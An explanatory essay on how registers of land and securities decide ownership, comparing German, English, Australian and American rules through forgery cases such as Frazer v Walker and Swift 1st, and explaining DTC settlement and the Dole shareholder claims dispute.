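# Digital registers of ownership, and who decides title when software and AI keep the records

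## What does it mean for ownership to be an entry in a register?

For land, company shares, bank money and internet domain names, the proof of ownership, and sometimes the ownership itself, is an entry in a list that somebody else keeps. A land registry lists the owners of plots, a company or its agent lists the shareholders, a bank lists what it owes each customer, and a domain registry lists who holds which name. Most of these lists are now databases, so selling an asset in practice means having an operator change a row.

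Suppose the owner listed in a land registry's database changes from A to B without A's agreement, while A still lives in the house. A may have lost the house, or only an accurate record of owning it, which a clerk can correct. The outcome depends on the country, how B came to be listed and, less obviously, whether anyone has since bought the house from B.

*Title* is the legally recognised right of ownership in a thing, and *possession* is physical control of it. A landlord, for example, has title to a flat that the tenant possesses. A *register* is an official or contractual list of who holds which right. Its *operator* is the body that runs it and can write to it, and *posting* means writing a new entry that changes the holder shown. *Finality* is the point after which nobody can undo a transfer by reversing the entry, so the earlier holder can get the thing back only through a new transfer.

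People owned land long before anyone kept registers. In *The Transfer of What?*, a study of how Australia moved land sales onto a digital platform, Keenan (2023) describes medieval English ceremonies for transferring land with a cut turf, and French ones at which the parties slapped an infant so that the child would remember the day and could later testify to it. Title rested on a history of possession and was relative, meaning that a court decided only which of two claimants had the better title. The big change came in 1858, when South Australia adopted Robert Torrens's system, under which the government keeps one authoritative record for each plot and guarantees its accuracy.

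### Entries that make an owner and entries that prove one

In German land law, an entry in the register is *constitutive*, meaning that ownership does not transfer without it. Under section 873 of the German Civil Code (in the translation provided by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice), a sale transfers ownership of land only if the seller and buyer agree on the transfer and the change is entered in the Land Register. A buyer who has signed, paid and moved in does not own the house until their name is in the register.

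Ownership of a bicycle, by contrast, passes under section 929 of the same Code when the owner hands it over and both sides agree that ownership is to pass. If a city keeps a register of bicycles and the buyer forgets to notify it, the buyer still owns the bicycle, and the entry naming the seller is wrong. Such an entry is *evidentiary*, meaning that it is proof of a right that arose outside the register, and better proof can defeat it.

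Some entries are both evidence of a legal status and a requirement for it. Section 127 of Britain's Companies Act, in the part headed *A company's members*, makes a company's list of members "prima facie evidence", meaning that a court accepts it until somebody shows otherwise. The law firm Herrington Carmichael, in *Register of members are they important*, also points to a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, *Bland v Keegan*, and to another section of the Act, under which a person who acquires shares becomes a member only once the company has entered their name.

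The German land entry works in much the same way, because section 873 requires an agreement as well as an entry. The entry is "constitutive" in the sense that nobody becomes owner by a sale without it, but a person can have an entry and still not be the owner. A good deal of loose talk about databases deciding who owns what treats this necessary condition as a sufficient one.

### A file of deeds or a statement of title

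Land registers also differ in what their operators record. The European Land Registry Association (ELRA) represents land registries across the European Union. In its *Annual Publication* (2017), board member Jan Moerkerke compares the main types of register.

A register of deeds is a file of documents. Seller and buyer sign a deed, and the registrar adds it to the file if it meets certain standards of form, generally without much investigation. The deed is evidence that a transaction took place, but it does not prove that the seller owned the property or that the buyer paid. The next buyer, usually with a notary's help, therefore has to work backwards through the file and check whether each seller was entitled to sell and whether the parties did what they had promised. The search stops at the point where long possession has cured any older defect, which Moerkerke puts at generally between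 10 and 30 years back.

A register of title states who owns a property. The registrar investigates before making an entry, then records the right itself, with the holder's name and any mortgages or other burdens on it. A buyer reads the current entry and need not investigate how the holder got title. Moerkerke calls such a register "at all times final", and adds that someone harmed by a wrongful entry sometimes gets only money. In England the entry conclusively determines who holds the legal title. Even so, nearly every register of title leaves out some rights that bind a buyer anyway.

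Moerkerke places registers with "public faith", where the state protects an honest buyer who relies on what the register shows, between these types. He thinks that most of what Europeans call title systems belong here, including Germany's, and that almost no country fits any of the types completely. The distinction between deeds and title also doesn't match the one between evidentiary and constitutive entries, since some countries that only file deeds still make filing a condition of the transfer.

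### Who can change the entry, and who can change the owner

Being able to change an entry in a register is different from having the legal power to transfer ownership, which ordinarily belongs to the owner. A forger who gets a false transfer past the registry can change an entry, as can a clerk who types the wrong plot number or an intruder who has the right password, but none of them has that power.

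If A's house is in Germany and B got into the register with forged papers, A is still the owner, because A and B never agreed on a transfer. But under section 891 a court presumes that the person in the register holds the right, so A has to prove otherwise. A can require B to consent to a correction, and this claim never expires. (Correction of a register by a court, a tribunal or the registrar is called *rectification*.) A can also ask a court to order an objection to be entered in the register as a warning to buyers. So far A has lost some time and legal fees.

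Then B sells to C. If C does not know that the register is wrong, and no objection is recorded in it, section 892 treats the register as correct in C's favour, and C becomes the owner. This is final in the sense above, so A cannot get the house back by having the entry reversed and is left to pursue B for money, if B can be found.

German law protects the victim of an ordinary theft better. Somebody who buys a stolen bicycle in a private sale does not become its owner by buying it, even in good faith, because section 935 rules out good-faith acquisition of stolen things (money and things sold at public auction are among the exceptions). The land register makes A's title easy to prove, but it also creates a risk of losing that title to an honest buyer, which the bicycle's owner does not face.

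Courts applying Torrens's system have disagreed about how soon A loses. The history is in Teh (1974), in *Breskvar v. Wall*, and begins with *Gibbs v Messer*, decided in 1891 by the Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from the colonies. Mrs Messer, a landowner in Victoria, went overseas and left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell. He forged a transfer to a fictitious Hugh Cameron, had "Cameron" registered as owner, mortgaged the land in Cameron's name to a couple called McIntyre for a large sum, and vanished before she returned. The Victorian courts let the McIntyres keep their mortgage. The Privy Council restored Mrs Messer as owner, free of the debt, because a man who did not exist could not have mortgaged anything and the McIntyres had dealt with a forger, not a registered owner. Lord Watson added that a forged transfer gives no valid title to the person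 who registers it, but that someone who later buys from that person in good faith does get one.

Teh finds this hard to follow because, if the forged entry gives its holder nothing, it is unclear what the holder passes on. That is a fair objection to Lord Watson's wording, but I doubt it defeats the rule.

The German Code avoids the puzzle because it bases C's title on what the register showed, not on any right B held.

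In *Frazer v Walker*, a New Zealand case of 1967, the Privy Council went further. Mrs Frazer owned a farm jointly with her husband, and she forged his signature on a mortgage to borrow £3,000. The lenders, who didn't know about the forgery, registered the mortgage, and when she failed to repay they sold the farm to Walker, who was also innocent. The judges ruled against Mr Frazer, holding that the mortgage was good from the moment of registration because it is "the registration and not its antecedents which vests and divests title". Under this rule, A loses to B as soon as B is registered, even without a later sale to C, if B is honest and someone else did the forging. Australia's High Court applied the same rule in 1971 in *Breskvar v Wall*, where a lender who held a signed transfer as security had fraudulently written in another man's name and registered him as owner. The Sydney law firm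 Swaab, in *Claims made by a person deprived of land title by fraud*, describes the result as "a system of title by registration, not a system of registration of title".

The Torrens statutes in Australia and New Zealand do not give forgers the power to transfer land. They make an exception for fraud, so a registered owner who took part in the forgery can lose the title. But a forger can create an entry in the register that an honest person relies on. Legislators and judges then decide whether that person or the original owner, who is also innocent, bears the loss, and they have decided differently at different times.

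### Why an entry matters to anyone

An entry in a register has effect because people and machines act on it. Buyers pay the person named in it. Banks, Moerkerke writes, want evidence of the owner and of existing burdens before they consider a loan. In Germany, a borrower who pays the registered holder of a mortgage, not knowing that the register names the wrong person, has generally paid validly. Courts start from the entry, and police who remove an occupier do so on a court's order. For domain names, the name servers (the computers that direct internet traffic to the right address) follow the registry's data without human involvement.

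If everyone who uses the register ignored the entry naming B as owner, B would have nothing. A would have won in court but still not have the house if they all kept acting on that entry after the ruling. Four things therefore matter for any register, and the registers of land, securities, money and domain names differ on all four.

1. **Who may instruct a change?** Until 2018 the land registry of New South Wales required the paper certificate of title before it would register a dealing. As Keenan explains, banks therefore held on to the certificates of mortgaged houses, so that borrowers could not sell behind their backs.
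2. **Who checks the instruction and posts the entry?** This can be an official who investigates, a clerk who looks at the form of a document, or a program.
3. **What legal effect does the entry have?** It may be proof, a condition of the transfer, or enough to transfer title even when the papers behind it are void.
4. **Who can reverse it, and until when?** The operator may be able to do so alone, or may need a court order or the consent of the person who would lose.

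### Does the operator decide, or only record?

There are two competing views of who decides title. In the first, the operator does, because whoever can write to the register controls the thing, and a court's ruling has little effect unless the operator carries it out. In the second, the operator only records what the law has settled, so a wrong entry is a mistake that someone with authority will correct.

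The land cases support the view that the operator only records, even where an owner lost a farm through a forged document. Mr Frazer lost his because of how a court read a statute that Parliament could have changed, not because of a registrar's decision.

The best case for the other answer comes from assets that exist only as data. Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues (2026), in *Property Without Law*, discuss artists who want a share of the price each time a work is resold. In the European Union, an artist has that right against every later seller. In the United States, an artist can only put it in the contract with the first buyer. If that buyer leaves it out of the next sale, the artist can claim damages from the first buyer but from no one else. OpenSea, an American marketplace for digital tokens, offered a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without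 a central registry) that pays the artist at each resale and copies the same term into the next contract. This gives the artist something that behaves like a property right without any change in American property law. Bechtold and colleagues call this "property without law" and stress that courts cannot soften its terms as they can with an ordinary right.

They say that breach is impossible only in theory, and that the ledger can split into two incompatible versions. The example also doesn't apply to all property. The program can enforce its own terms because the token never leaves the ledger, but with a house, somebody has to go and change the locks. An operator's control is probably weakest over land and strongest over things like domain names, which exist only in the register. We can test this by looking at cases where the entry and the law disagreed and seeing who ended up with the property.

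The question has come up for AI systems because operators already let software post many entries after fixed checks, and some have begun to use AI on the supporting documents. An AI agent with write access, meaning it can change records itself and not only suggest changes to a person, could make a wrong entry just as a forger or a careless clerk can. Anyone who expects human ownership to restrain such systems is relying on title to hold against whoever keeps the register.

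## Who decides who owns a piece of land?

In England and Wales, HM Land Registry, a government department headed by the Chief Land Registrar, runs a register of title. According to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the register holds more than 27 million titles, which cover over 90% of the land. The state guarantees the entries, as under Torrens's system. Part of that guarantee is a promise of compensation, so an owner who relies on it may lose the house and receive money instead.

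### From the sale to the entry

The buyer and seller of an English house rarely deal with the registry themselves. Each usually hires a conveyancer (a solicitor or other licensed specialist in property transfers), who checks the client's identity, reads the existing register entry and prepares a deed of transfer for signature. On the agreed day, the buyer pays and receives the keys. The buyer's conveyancer then pays the tax on the purchase and applies to the registry to change the owner's name, so the seller may have spent the money before the registrar learns of the sale.

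The registry received about 4.6 million applications to change the register in the year to March 2026, nine in ten of them online. Its caseworkers (or its software, for some simple applications) compare the papers with the existing entry. Around 800,000 times a year, they write to an applicant because something is missing. They don't normally meet the seller, and they depend largely on conveyancers to check that the person who signed as the owner really was the owner, which is the important point in a fraud.

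Since August 2025 the registry has also accepted deeds with a "qualified electronic signature". A signing service first confirms the signer's identity, with checks such as facial recognition, and the deed needs no witness. These checks are probably a better safeguard than a witness who may never have seen the signer before, but private firms carry them out.

The registry completes nearly half of all applications within a week, but some take far longer. By March 2026, 95% of outstanding applications of each main type were less than nine months old, down from nearly 20 months in 2023. *‘Meaningful progress’ in outstanding applications, HMLR annual report reveals*, in Today's Conveyancer, put the number still waiting at 433,000.

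A buyer waiting to be registered as the owner has paid for the house and may live in it, but the seller still holds the legal title. Section 24 of the Land Registration Act 2002 lets the buyer use many of an owner's powers in the meantime. It doesn't cover acts that only a legal owner can perform, according to a digest of cases in Central London Lawyer (2019). In *Pye v Stodday Land*, for example, the judge held that a notice ending a farm tenancy had to come from the legal landlord.

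### A void transfer can still make an owner

Suppose an impostor pretends to be A and sells A's house to B, who is honest and pays the full price. A never signed anything, so the transfer is void, meaning it has no legal effect. The registry is unaware of the fraud and records B as the owner.

If a person is registered as owner of a legal estate (the English term for ownership of a freehold or a lease) that would not otherwise be theirs, section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* treats it as "vested in him as a result of the registration". The government's *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) give a forged transfer as an example. If B is registered as owner of A's house through a forged transfer, B owns the house in England, whereas A would still own it in Germany.

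For some years English judges softened this. In *Malory v Cheshire Homes* (2002), a British company dishonestly obtained a land certificate for land owned by a British Virgin Islands company with the same name, and sold the land to Cheshire Homes. The Court of Appeal held that Cheshire Homes, though registered, had only the bare legal estate. The first company kept the *beneficial* ownership, which is the right to the use and value of the land. On that reasoning, a victim like A loses only the legal estate. In a case reported by Estates Gazette, an owner relied on *Malory* after he found a stranger registered in his place following a sale he said he had never authorised.

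The Court of Appeal abandoned this view in *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015). Lord Justice Patten wrote that "it is registration rather than the transfer which confers title", and that an owner's legal and beneficial rights go together unless there is a trust. B therefore owns the house in full. The judges in *Malory* had not considered a 1984 decision in which the same court accepted that someone registered through a forged transfer can validly mortgage and sell the land, and they had not been shown a relevant section of the older Land Registration Act.

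### Changing the entry back

B may still lose it. Under Schedule 4 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, a court or the registrar can alter the register to correct a mistake. If the correction harms the title of a registered owner, it counts as rectification and special rules apply. The court must normally order the correction unless there are exceptional circumstances. But if the registered owner possesses the land, the court cannot take it away without the owner's consent, except in two situations:

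- the owner caused the mistake, or substantially contributed to it, by fraud or lack of proper care;
- it would be unjust for some other reason to leave the register as it is.

The outcome therefore depends largely on who is in the house. If A still lives there when the fraud comes to light, A should get the title back. If B has moved in, A has to show that B was careless or that leaving B there would be unjust. HM Land Registry (2025) warns that landlords and owners of second homes are particularly vulnerable to fraud. When a house is empty, nobody is there to notice the sale, and the buyer can take possession at once.

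The protection can defeat an owner whose right nobody seriously doubts. In the Court of Appeal's *Walker Scott v Burton Samford* (2013), the registry had mistakenly registered Mr and Mrs Burton as holders of a lordship and owners of a fell, a stretch of open upland that probably belonged to the Crown. Their opponents got the lordship entry corrected and were surprised to fail on the fell, since one mistake had led to the other. The Burtons kept the land because they were in possession of it.

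Parliament never defined "mistake", and Hicks, writing in *The Lawyer*, describes the complex litigation that followed. In *NRAM v Evans* the Court of Appeal held that whether an entry was a mistake depends on the circumstances when the registry made it. A forged transfer is void from the start, so registering it is a mistake even if no clerk could have known. But if an owner is tricked into signing a transfer, the transfer is only *voidable*, meaning valid until a court cancels it. An entry made before then was correct at the time, so the power to correct mistakes does not cover it. The court applied similar reasoning in *Antoine v Barclays Bank* (2018), where a man had become registered owner through a court order obtained with forged documents and had then mortgaged the property. The order was binding until a court set it aside, so registering the bank's mortgage was not a mistake.

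### Safe at once, or only after the next sale

A registered title is *indefeasible* if nobody can overturn it by pointing to a defect in how the holder got it. Legal systems that protect buyers after a forgery differ over which buyer they protect. Suppose a forger sells A's land to B, who buys it in good faith. Under *immediate* indefeasibility, B's title is secure as soon as the registry records it. Under *deferred* indefeasibility, A can still recover the land from B, but not from C, who buys it from B in good faith.

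*Frazer v Walker*, the case of the New Zealand farm, is the classic authority for immediate indefeasibility, and Lord Watson's statement in *Gibbs v Messer* is an early version of the deferred rule. The main argument for the deferred rule is that B dealt with the forger and had some chance of catching him, while C had none. An immediate rule lets buyers and lenders rely on their own registration without investigating the previous signature, which makes sales cheaper and loans easier to get. But under that rule A can lose the land despite having had no chance to prevent the fraud.

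English law combines parts of both. B gets full title immediately, as in *Frazer v Walker*, but can lose it if the register is rectified. The legal scholar Elizabeth Cooke calls this "qualified indefeasibility". The state then compensates whichever innocent party loses, and *Swift 1st* was a dispute about that compensation.

In 2006 somebody forged a mortgage over Mrs Rani's home in Ilford, east of London, in favour of a lender called GE Money. The next month somebody forged a second mortgage, for £64,500, in favour of a lender called Swift 1st. Swift used £34,403 of the loan to pay off GE Money and sent the rest by a cheque made out to Mrs Rani, who never received the money. The registry entered Swift's mortgage. When nobody paid the interest, Swift went to court for possession of the house. Mrs Rani replied that she had signed neither mortgage, and Swift accepted this. In January 2009 the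 court, with Swift's agreement, ordered the registry to delete the entry.

Swift then claimed an indemnity from the registry under Schedule 8 of the Act, which entitles a person to compensation for loss caused by rectification. The registrar refused. He argued that Mrs Rani had been living in the house throughout, and that the rights of someone in occupation can bind a lender even if the register does not mention them. In his view, Swift's mortgage had therefore been liable to removal from the first day, so deleting it caused Swift no loss. He relied on a 1933 case, *Chowood*, in which a registered owner got no compensation after losing some woodland to a neighbour who had already gained rights to it by long possession.

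Patten did not find the question easy, but he ruled for Swift. Under a special rule in Schedule 8, if the register is rectified, anyone who claims in good faith under a forged document is treated as having suffered a loss "as if the disposition had not been forged". Swift received £90,658.99. It would be hard to defend the result if the registrar had won, because a lender caught by the same forgery would have received compensation only if the owner was not occupying the property.

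Mrs Rani kept her house free of the mortgage, and the registry bore the loss. If Mr Frazer had farmed in Essex and acted before his wife's lenders sold the land, he would probably have kept it free of the mortgage too. Schedule 4's special protection for registered owners in possession does not cover mortgage lenders.

### The house in Luton

In November 2021 the BBC reported the case of the Reverend Mike Hall. He was working in north Wales that August when neighbours rang to say someone was in his terraced house in Luton. He drove back and found that his key no longer worked, his furniture and carpets were gone and a builder was at work inside. An impostor had sold the house for £131,000. Hall checked the register online and saw that it had listed the buyer as owner since 4 August.

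The police officers who came told Hall that this was a civil matter and that he should leave. The force later opened a fraud investigation. The officers' first response was close to the law on who owned the house. Hall owned it until the register entry changed, whatever the impostor had signed or the buyer had paid. Section 58 then made the buyer the owner. The impostor had still committed a crime, which the police could investigate without anyone deciding who owned the house.

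Hall had good grounds for calling the entry a mistake, since he had not signed the transfer, but the buyer had taken possession. Unless the buyer gave up the house voluntarily, a court would have to ask whether the buyer or the buyer's conveyancer had overlooked something, or whether it was unjust to leave Hall without his home. Hall could argue that he had done nothing wrong and that money would compensate the buyer, who had owned the house for a few weeks. The buyer could argue that money would compensate Hall too. When the BBC reported the story, no court had settled the dispute and Hall did not have his house back.

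A fraud is much simpler to remedy if the registry learns of it before making the entry. HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service emails owners when somebody applies to change their entry. Today's Conveyancer reports that, in one case, owners who received an alert went to the property and found new locks and a "For Sale" sign. The registry cancelled the application, so they never lost ownership.

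### What the guarantee costs

In 2025–26 HM Land Registry stopped 63 fraudulent registrations, which it values at more than £63 million. It paid £2,441,709 in indemnity on 775 claims, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims the year before. These figures come from an unaudited appendix to the annual report. The financial review in the same report gives £1.6 million against 948 claims for 2025–26, without explaining the difference.

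Most of the claims were small. The registry paid 341 claims for errors in filed extracts, about £83,000 in total. Five claims for fraud and forgery accounted for 38% of the money paid, and one forged transfer of an entire property cost £580,183. According to HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025), the registry made four payments for fraud in the previous year, totalling £398,964.

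The indemnity bill comes to about 53 pence for each application to change the register. That is low, but it doesn't reflect every wrong entry, because victims can take years to discover a fraud and claim. At the end of March 2026 the registry had set aside £43.3 million for future payments, including £33.7 million for errors already in the register that nobody had yet claimed for. It says the number of these errors is unknown. The 1,072 new claims in 2025–26 included nine for fraud, together worth just over £6 million.

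Claimants also don't always receive the full amount they claim. The claims the registry paid in 2025–26 had a maximum recorded value of £5.8 million, more than twice what it paid. Under Schedule 8, a person gets nothing for a loss that results even partly from their own fraud, or wholly from their own lack of proper care.

### The same fraud in Germany and the United States

Under German law, Hall would have kept his house. That law protects honest buyers who rely on the register, but only when the register names the wrong owner. In Luton the register correctly named Hall until the sale, and the buyer was mistaken about who was selling. German law does not protect buyers from that mistake, so the buyer would have been registered as owner without owning the house. Hall could then have lost it only through a resale to an honest buyer who relied on the new entry.

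In the United States, local offices generally keep registers of deeds. An entry in the register is only evidence of ownership. Courts generally treat a forged deed as void even after it is recorded, so the owner keeps the land and the buyer bears the loss.

American buyers cover that risk with private title insurance. BTW Media, in an article comparing land records with registers of internet addresses, stresses that the insurer is separate from the recording office. The insurer searches the history, prices the risk, excludes what it does not want to cover and promises payment under a contract. Lenders and owners have separate policies, so a buyer who has paid only for the lender's policy can lose the house while the insurance money goes to the bank.

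| An impostor sells A's house to an honest buyer, B | Who owns it once the office has entered or recorded B? | Can A get it back? | Who compensates the loser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | B | Usually, but it is hard if B has taken possession | HM Land Registry |
| Australia and New Zealand | B, in general | Generally not, if B is honest | The state's guarantee |
| Germany | A | Yes, until an honest buyer acquires it from B | Mainly the impostor, if anyone finds him |
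| United States | A, in general | A has not lost it | B's title insurer, if B has a policy |

### Who prepares the instruction

The table assumes that the impostor has already got an application through. Whether he can depends mostly on people outside the registry, and in Australia partly on a company. According to Keenan, several state and territory governments set up a company in the late 2000s to build an online system for property sales, and allowed the major banks to buy shares in it. Conveyancers and banks use the system, Property Exchange Australia (PEXA), to prepare the documents, exchange the money and lodge the transfer with the state registry. In 2011 the state land registrars formed a council to write model rules for such platforms. New South Wales made conveyancing fully electronic in October 2021, so its lawyers and banks could no longer use paper.

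PEXA's chief executive assured conveyancers in a 2019 video that the company was "not going to do conveyancing work". Keenan partly agrees, but argues that the platform changes what the work consists of. Under the paper system, landowners could, at least technically, transfer their own land, and an owner without a mortgage held the paper certificate of title. She calls the platforms "very exclusive", and the certificate no longer exists. She concludes that the owner matters less in the new system, and that its main purpose is to reduce risk for the institutions that take part.

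An entry has the same legal effect as it did on paper, so PEXA does not decide title in that sense. But an owner who wants to sell must now go through an intermediary with access to a platform, which changes who may instruct the registry. How much this matters depends on how strictly the registrars use their power over the platforms' rules. They can, for instance, insist on better identity checks and allow rival operators in. If they leave the design to the banks, Keenan's worry looks well founded.

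English conveyancers have much of the same influence. The registrar can refuse a defective application but cannot tell when a convincing one comes from an impostor, and an owner who has not set up a Property Alert may hear nothing until the sale is over.

### How far the registrar decides

The registrar's entry decides who owns land more completely in England than in Germany or the United States, because an entry there can make someone the owner even if the transfer to them was invalid. The registrar has little choice about whether to make an entry. An application goes through if the papers are in order, and the registrar must carry out a court order for rectification.

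In 1906 the Court of Appeal refused compensation to a Mr Odell, who had paid for a mortgage based on a forged transfer. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams called the registrar's entry of Mr Odell's name "a mere ministerial act", meaning a clerical duty that involves no judgment about ownership, so it gave him no new right. Parliament has since reversed the result. Someone registered through a forged transfer now becomes the legal owner, and an innocent holder who loses the land when the register is corrected can claim compensation. The registry's checks are still largely clerical, and a careful forger can pass them. An owner who discovers the fraud in time can have the application cancelled, but one who discovers it later has to go to court, where the fact that an honest buyer has moved in may count for more than the fraud.

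## Who decides who owns a share or a bond?

Unlike a land register, which names the owner of a house, the shareholder list of a large American company usually records most of the shares under one name, Cede & Co. Few of the people who think of themselves as the company's shareholders appear on it. Cede is a New York partnership that acts as *nominee* for the Depository Trust Company (DTC), meaning it holds shares in its own name on behalf of others. DTC is the main American *central securities depository* (CSD), the body at the top of the chain of accounts through which investors hold shares and bonds.

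In the 1960s, selling American shares normally meant carrying paper certificates from one firm to another. By the end of the decade, so many certificates were in transit that theft, fraud and loss had become serious risks. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) was set up in 1973 to solve this problem. It gathered the certificates in one place under one name and recorded later sales as entries in its members' accounts. These members, called participants, are mostly banks and brokers, and they own DTC's parent company, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). According to DTC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), DTC processed about 506 million transactions in 2025, worth $258 trillion.

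Suppose a company has issued 100 shares, all held at DTC. Anna owns 50 and Ben owns 10, both through a broker called North. A pension fund owns the other 40 through a bank called South.

| Who keeps the ledger | What it shows | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| The company or its agent | Cede & Co.: 100 | The company |
| DTC | North: 60, South: 40 | DTC, while North and South each see their own balance |
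| North | Anna: 50, Ben: 10 | North, while Anna and Ben each see their own balance |
| South | Pension fund: 40 | South and the fund |

If Anna sells 10 shares to Ben, North changes its own books and DTC does nothing. If she sells them to the pension fund, DTC moves 10 shares from North's account to South's. The company's list shows Cede with 100 shares in both cases.

Bonds pass through the same chain. On the day a short-term company note falls due, DTC's system moves it from the holder's account to the issuer's paying agent in return for payment, without waiting for the holder to act.

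The person named in each ledger has a different right. DTC has legal title to the shares through Cede. North has a beneficial interest in 60% of DTC's pool of this company's shares, but no claim to particular shares. Anna's right is harder to describe, and the drafters of American commercial law had to create a new kind of right for people in her position.

### When a sale becomes final

Suppose the pension fund agrees on a Monday to buy 10 of Anna's shares for $50 each. American trades used to settle three business days later, then two, and since 28 May 2024 the standard has been one, as DTC (2024) explained in a rule filing. So on Tuesday North has to deliver 10 shares and South has to pay $500. Neither wants to go first, and DTC links the two obligations in a procedure known as *delivery versus payment*:

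1. North instructs DTC to deliver 10 shares to South's account against $500.
2. In most cases South can review the instruction and reject it.
3. DTC's system checks that South won't owe more than its limit, which is never above $2.15 billion, and that both firms have enough collateral at DTC to cover whatever they owe. A delivery that fails these checks has to wait. If it still fails at the cut-off time, North can try again the next day.
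4. DTC takes the 10 shares out of North's account, credits North with $500 and charges South $500. North can no longer cancel. Under its own rules, DTC now owns the shares until the evening.
5. At the end of the day, DTC adds up what each participant owes and is due, and only the differences move, between banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. DTC then credits the shares to South.

After the last step, the transfer is final and DTC's rules don't allow it to be reversed. If North delivered 20 shares instead of 10 by mistake, South would have to make a new delivery to return the extra 10. Under English law, land transfers are much easier to reopen, since a court can correct the register years after a forged sale.

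If South fails to pay that evening, it doesn't get the shares, but North still gets its $500. To pay North, DTC can sell the shares, borrow against them, or use a cash fund that all participants contribute to. It keeps enough money available to cover the failure of its largest participant and that firm's affiliates, so two large failures on the same day could be more than it can cover.

Many stock market trades settle slightly differently. The National Securities Clearing Corporation, a sister company of DTC, first nets them against each other, and DTC then moves the remaining shares without a matching payment.

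### What Anna owns

After DTC finishes, North and South still have to update their own books. Anna's remaining 40 shares exist only as an entry at North. Under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has enacted, that entry gives her a *security entitlement*. The official comment on section 8-503, reprinted in the D.C. Code (1997), describes the entitlement as "a package of rights and interests" against her own broker and the property the broker holds.

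North must keep enough shares to match its customers' entitlements, pass on dividends, vote as Anna directs and transfer the shares when she tells it to. DTC owes similar duties to North, but not to Anna. If an impostor persuaded North to sell her shares, she would have to seek a remedy from North, and generally could not recover the shares from the buyer.

The shares that North holds for its customers don't belong to North, so its ordinary creditors can't take them. But the law doesn't guarantee that all the shares are there. If North wrongly sold 15 of the 60 shares in the table, it would have 45 left at DTC and would have to buy 15 more. If it couldn't, Article 8 would give Anna and Ben proportionate interests in the remaining shares, 37.5 for her and 7.5 for him, regardless of who bought first.

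If North is insolvent, a different rule may apply. In the liquidation of an American stockbroker, the law generally pools all the customers' property and divides it among them in proportion to the dollar value of each customer's total holdings. A customer who never owned shares in this company could therefore bear part of the loss.

Anna might prefer to recover the 15 shares from whoever bought them. Article 8 lets customers pursue a buyer only if the broker is insolvent and short of shares, and then only in narrow circumstances. Even then, under New York's version of the Code, which governs DTC, they have no claim against a buyer who paid, obtained control of the shares and "does not act in collusion" with the broker (Public.law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 8-503*, 2014). German land law protects a buyer who doesn't know that the register is wrong, but the American rule can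 protect even one who suspected the broker, so long as the buyer took no part in the wrongdoing. It can protect a lender that accepted customers' shares as security in the same way.

The official comment gives two reasons. First, the buyer may be a pension fund or a broker with customers of its own, so taking the shares back would often just move the loss from one group of investors to another. Second, a duty to investigate sellers would slow every honest sale. The drafters had seen this happen after an 1848 case, *Lowry v. Commercial & Farmers' Bank*, under which a company could be liable for registering a transfer by a trustee it had any reason to suspect. Companies protected themselves by demanding many documents, which made transfers by trustees slow and cumbersome.

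This is convincing for ordinary share trades, where the buyer seldom knows the seller and the victim can buy identical shares if somebody provides the money. It is less convincing when a bank lends to a struggling broker, because the bank could easily ask whose shares it is taking as security.

### More claims than shares

Article 8 assumes that somebody can identify the entitlement holders, but nobody could in *In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, a case before the Delaware judge Laster (2017).

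Dole, the fruit company, went private on 1 November 2013 in a merger that paid shareholders $13.50 a share. Shareholders sued, and in December 2015 the defendants agreed to pay another $2.74 a share plus interest, about $115.8 million in total. The settlement covered 36,793,758 shares, but the firm handling the claims, A.B. Data, received apparently valid claims for 49,164,415.

A.B. Data reviewed the claims again and compared the largest ones with DTC's list of each participant's balance on the day of the merger. This reduced the excess of about 12.4 million shares by only 48,758. A.B. Data then wrote to 127 DTC participants, and 18 replied.

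DTC had frozen participants' positions in Dole shares at the close of business on the merger date and produced the list at 6 p.m. Nothing in the judgment suggests that any balance on the list was wrong. There were two other causes.

Trades then took three business days to settle, and more than 32 million Dole shares changed hands in the last three days. If Anna had sold 10 Dole shares to the pension fund on the final afternoon, DTC would still have shown them in North's account. Both North and the fund could have claimed for them.

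The other cause was short selling, in which a trader borrows shares, sells them and later buys others to return. Traders had sold about 2.9 million Dole shares short by 31 October. Brokers can often lend a customer's shares without the customer knowing. The customer then still thinks she owns the shares, although the short seller has sold them to someone else, and both she and the buyer have paperwork to support a claim.

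To identify the real owners, A.B. Data would have needed records from over 800 banks and brokers, and perhaps from their clients. The court had no practical way to make them cooperate. Even with the records, someone would have had to interpret the lending contracts behind each borrowed share, which Laster called "a forensic audit of herculean proportions".

Laster let the lawyers pay the money to the registered holders, including Cede, so that it would pass through DTC to the participants and from them to their customers, as the merger price had. He relied on the Delaware rule that a company need only recognise its registered holders. If he had divided the money among everyone who claimed, a quarter of it would have gone to people with no right to it. DTC's basic fee for the payment was $2,250, whereas the claims process had already cost about $180,000. Banks and brokers had to settle any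 disputes with their customers, as they had for the merger price.

He also reasoned that investors who hold shares through a broker have chosen the risk that the broker makes a mistake. That seems harsh on someone who opened an ordinary account and has never heard of Cede. But the new method probably helped small investors, because the original plan would have paid only those who filed a claim, and large institutions have systems for doing that.

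Under today's one-day settlement cycle, fewer trades would be unsettled on the day of a merger, but some still would be. About 18.2 million Dole shares, more than half of those traded in those three days, were traded on the last day. A shorter cycle also doesn't solve the problem of borrowed shares. Laster thought the same faults probably affected every claims process of this kind, and that Dole was unusual only because the gap was big enough to notice.

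Investors can also lose rights through an entry they never see. Laster mentions a 2015 ruling on the buyout of the computer maker Dell, in which some investors lost their right to have a court set the price of their shares because an administrative change had altered the nominee's name on the certificates. The investors had no part in that change.

### Tokens that DTC can take back

Laster suggested in a footnote that a distributed ledger could solve the problem by keeping a single, current list of shareholders. DTC now uses blockchains for some of its records but has not built that list.

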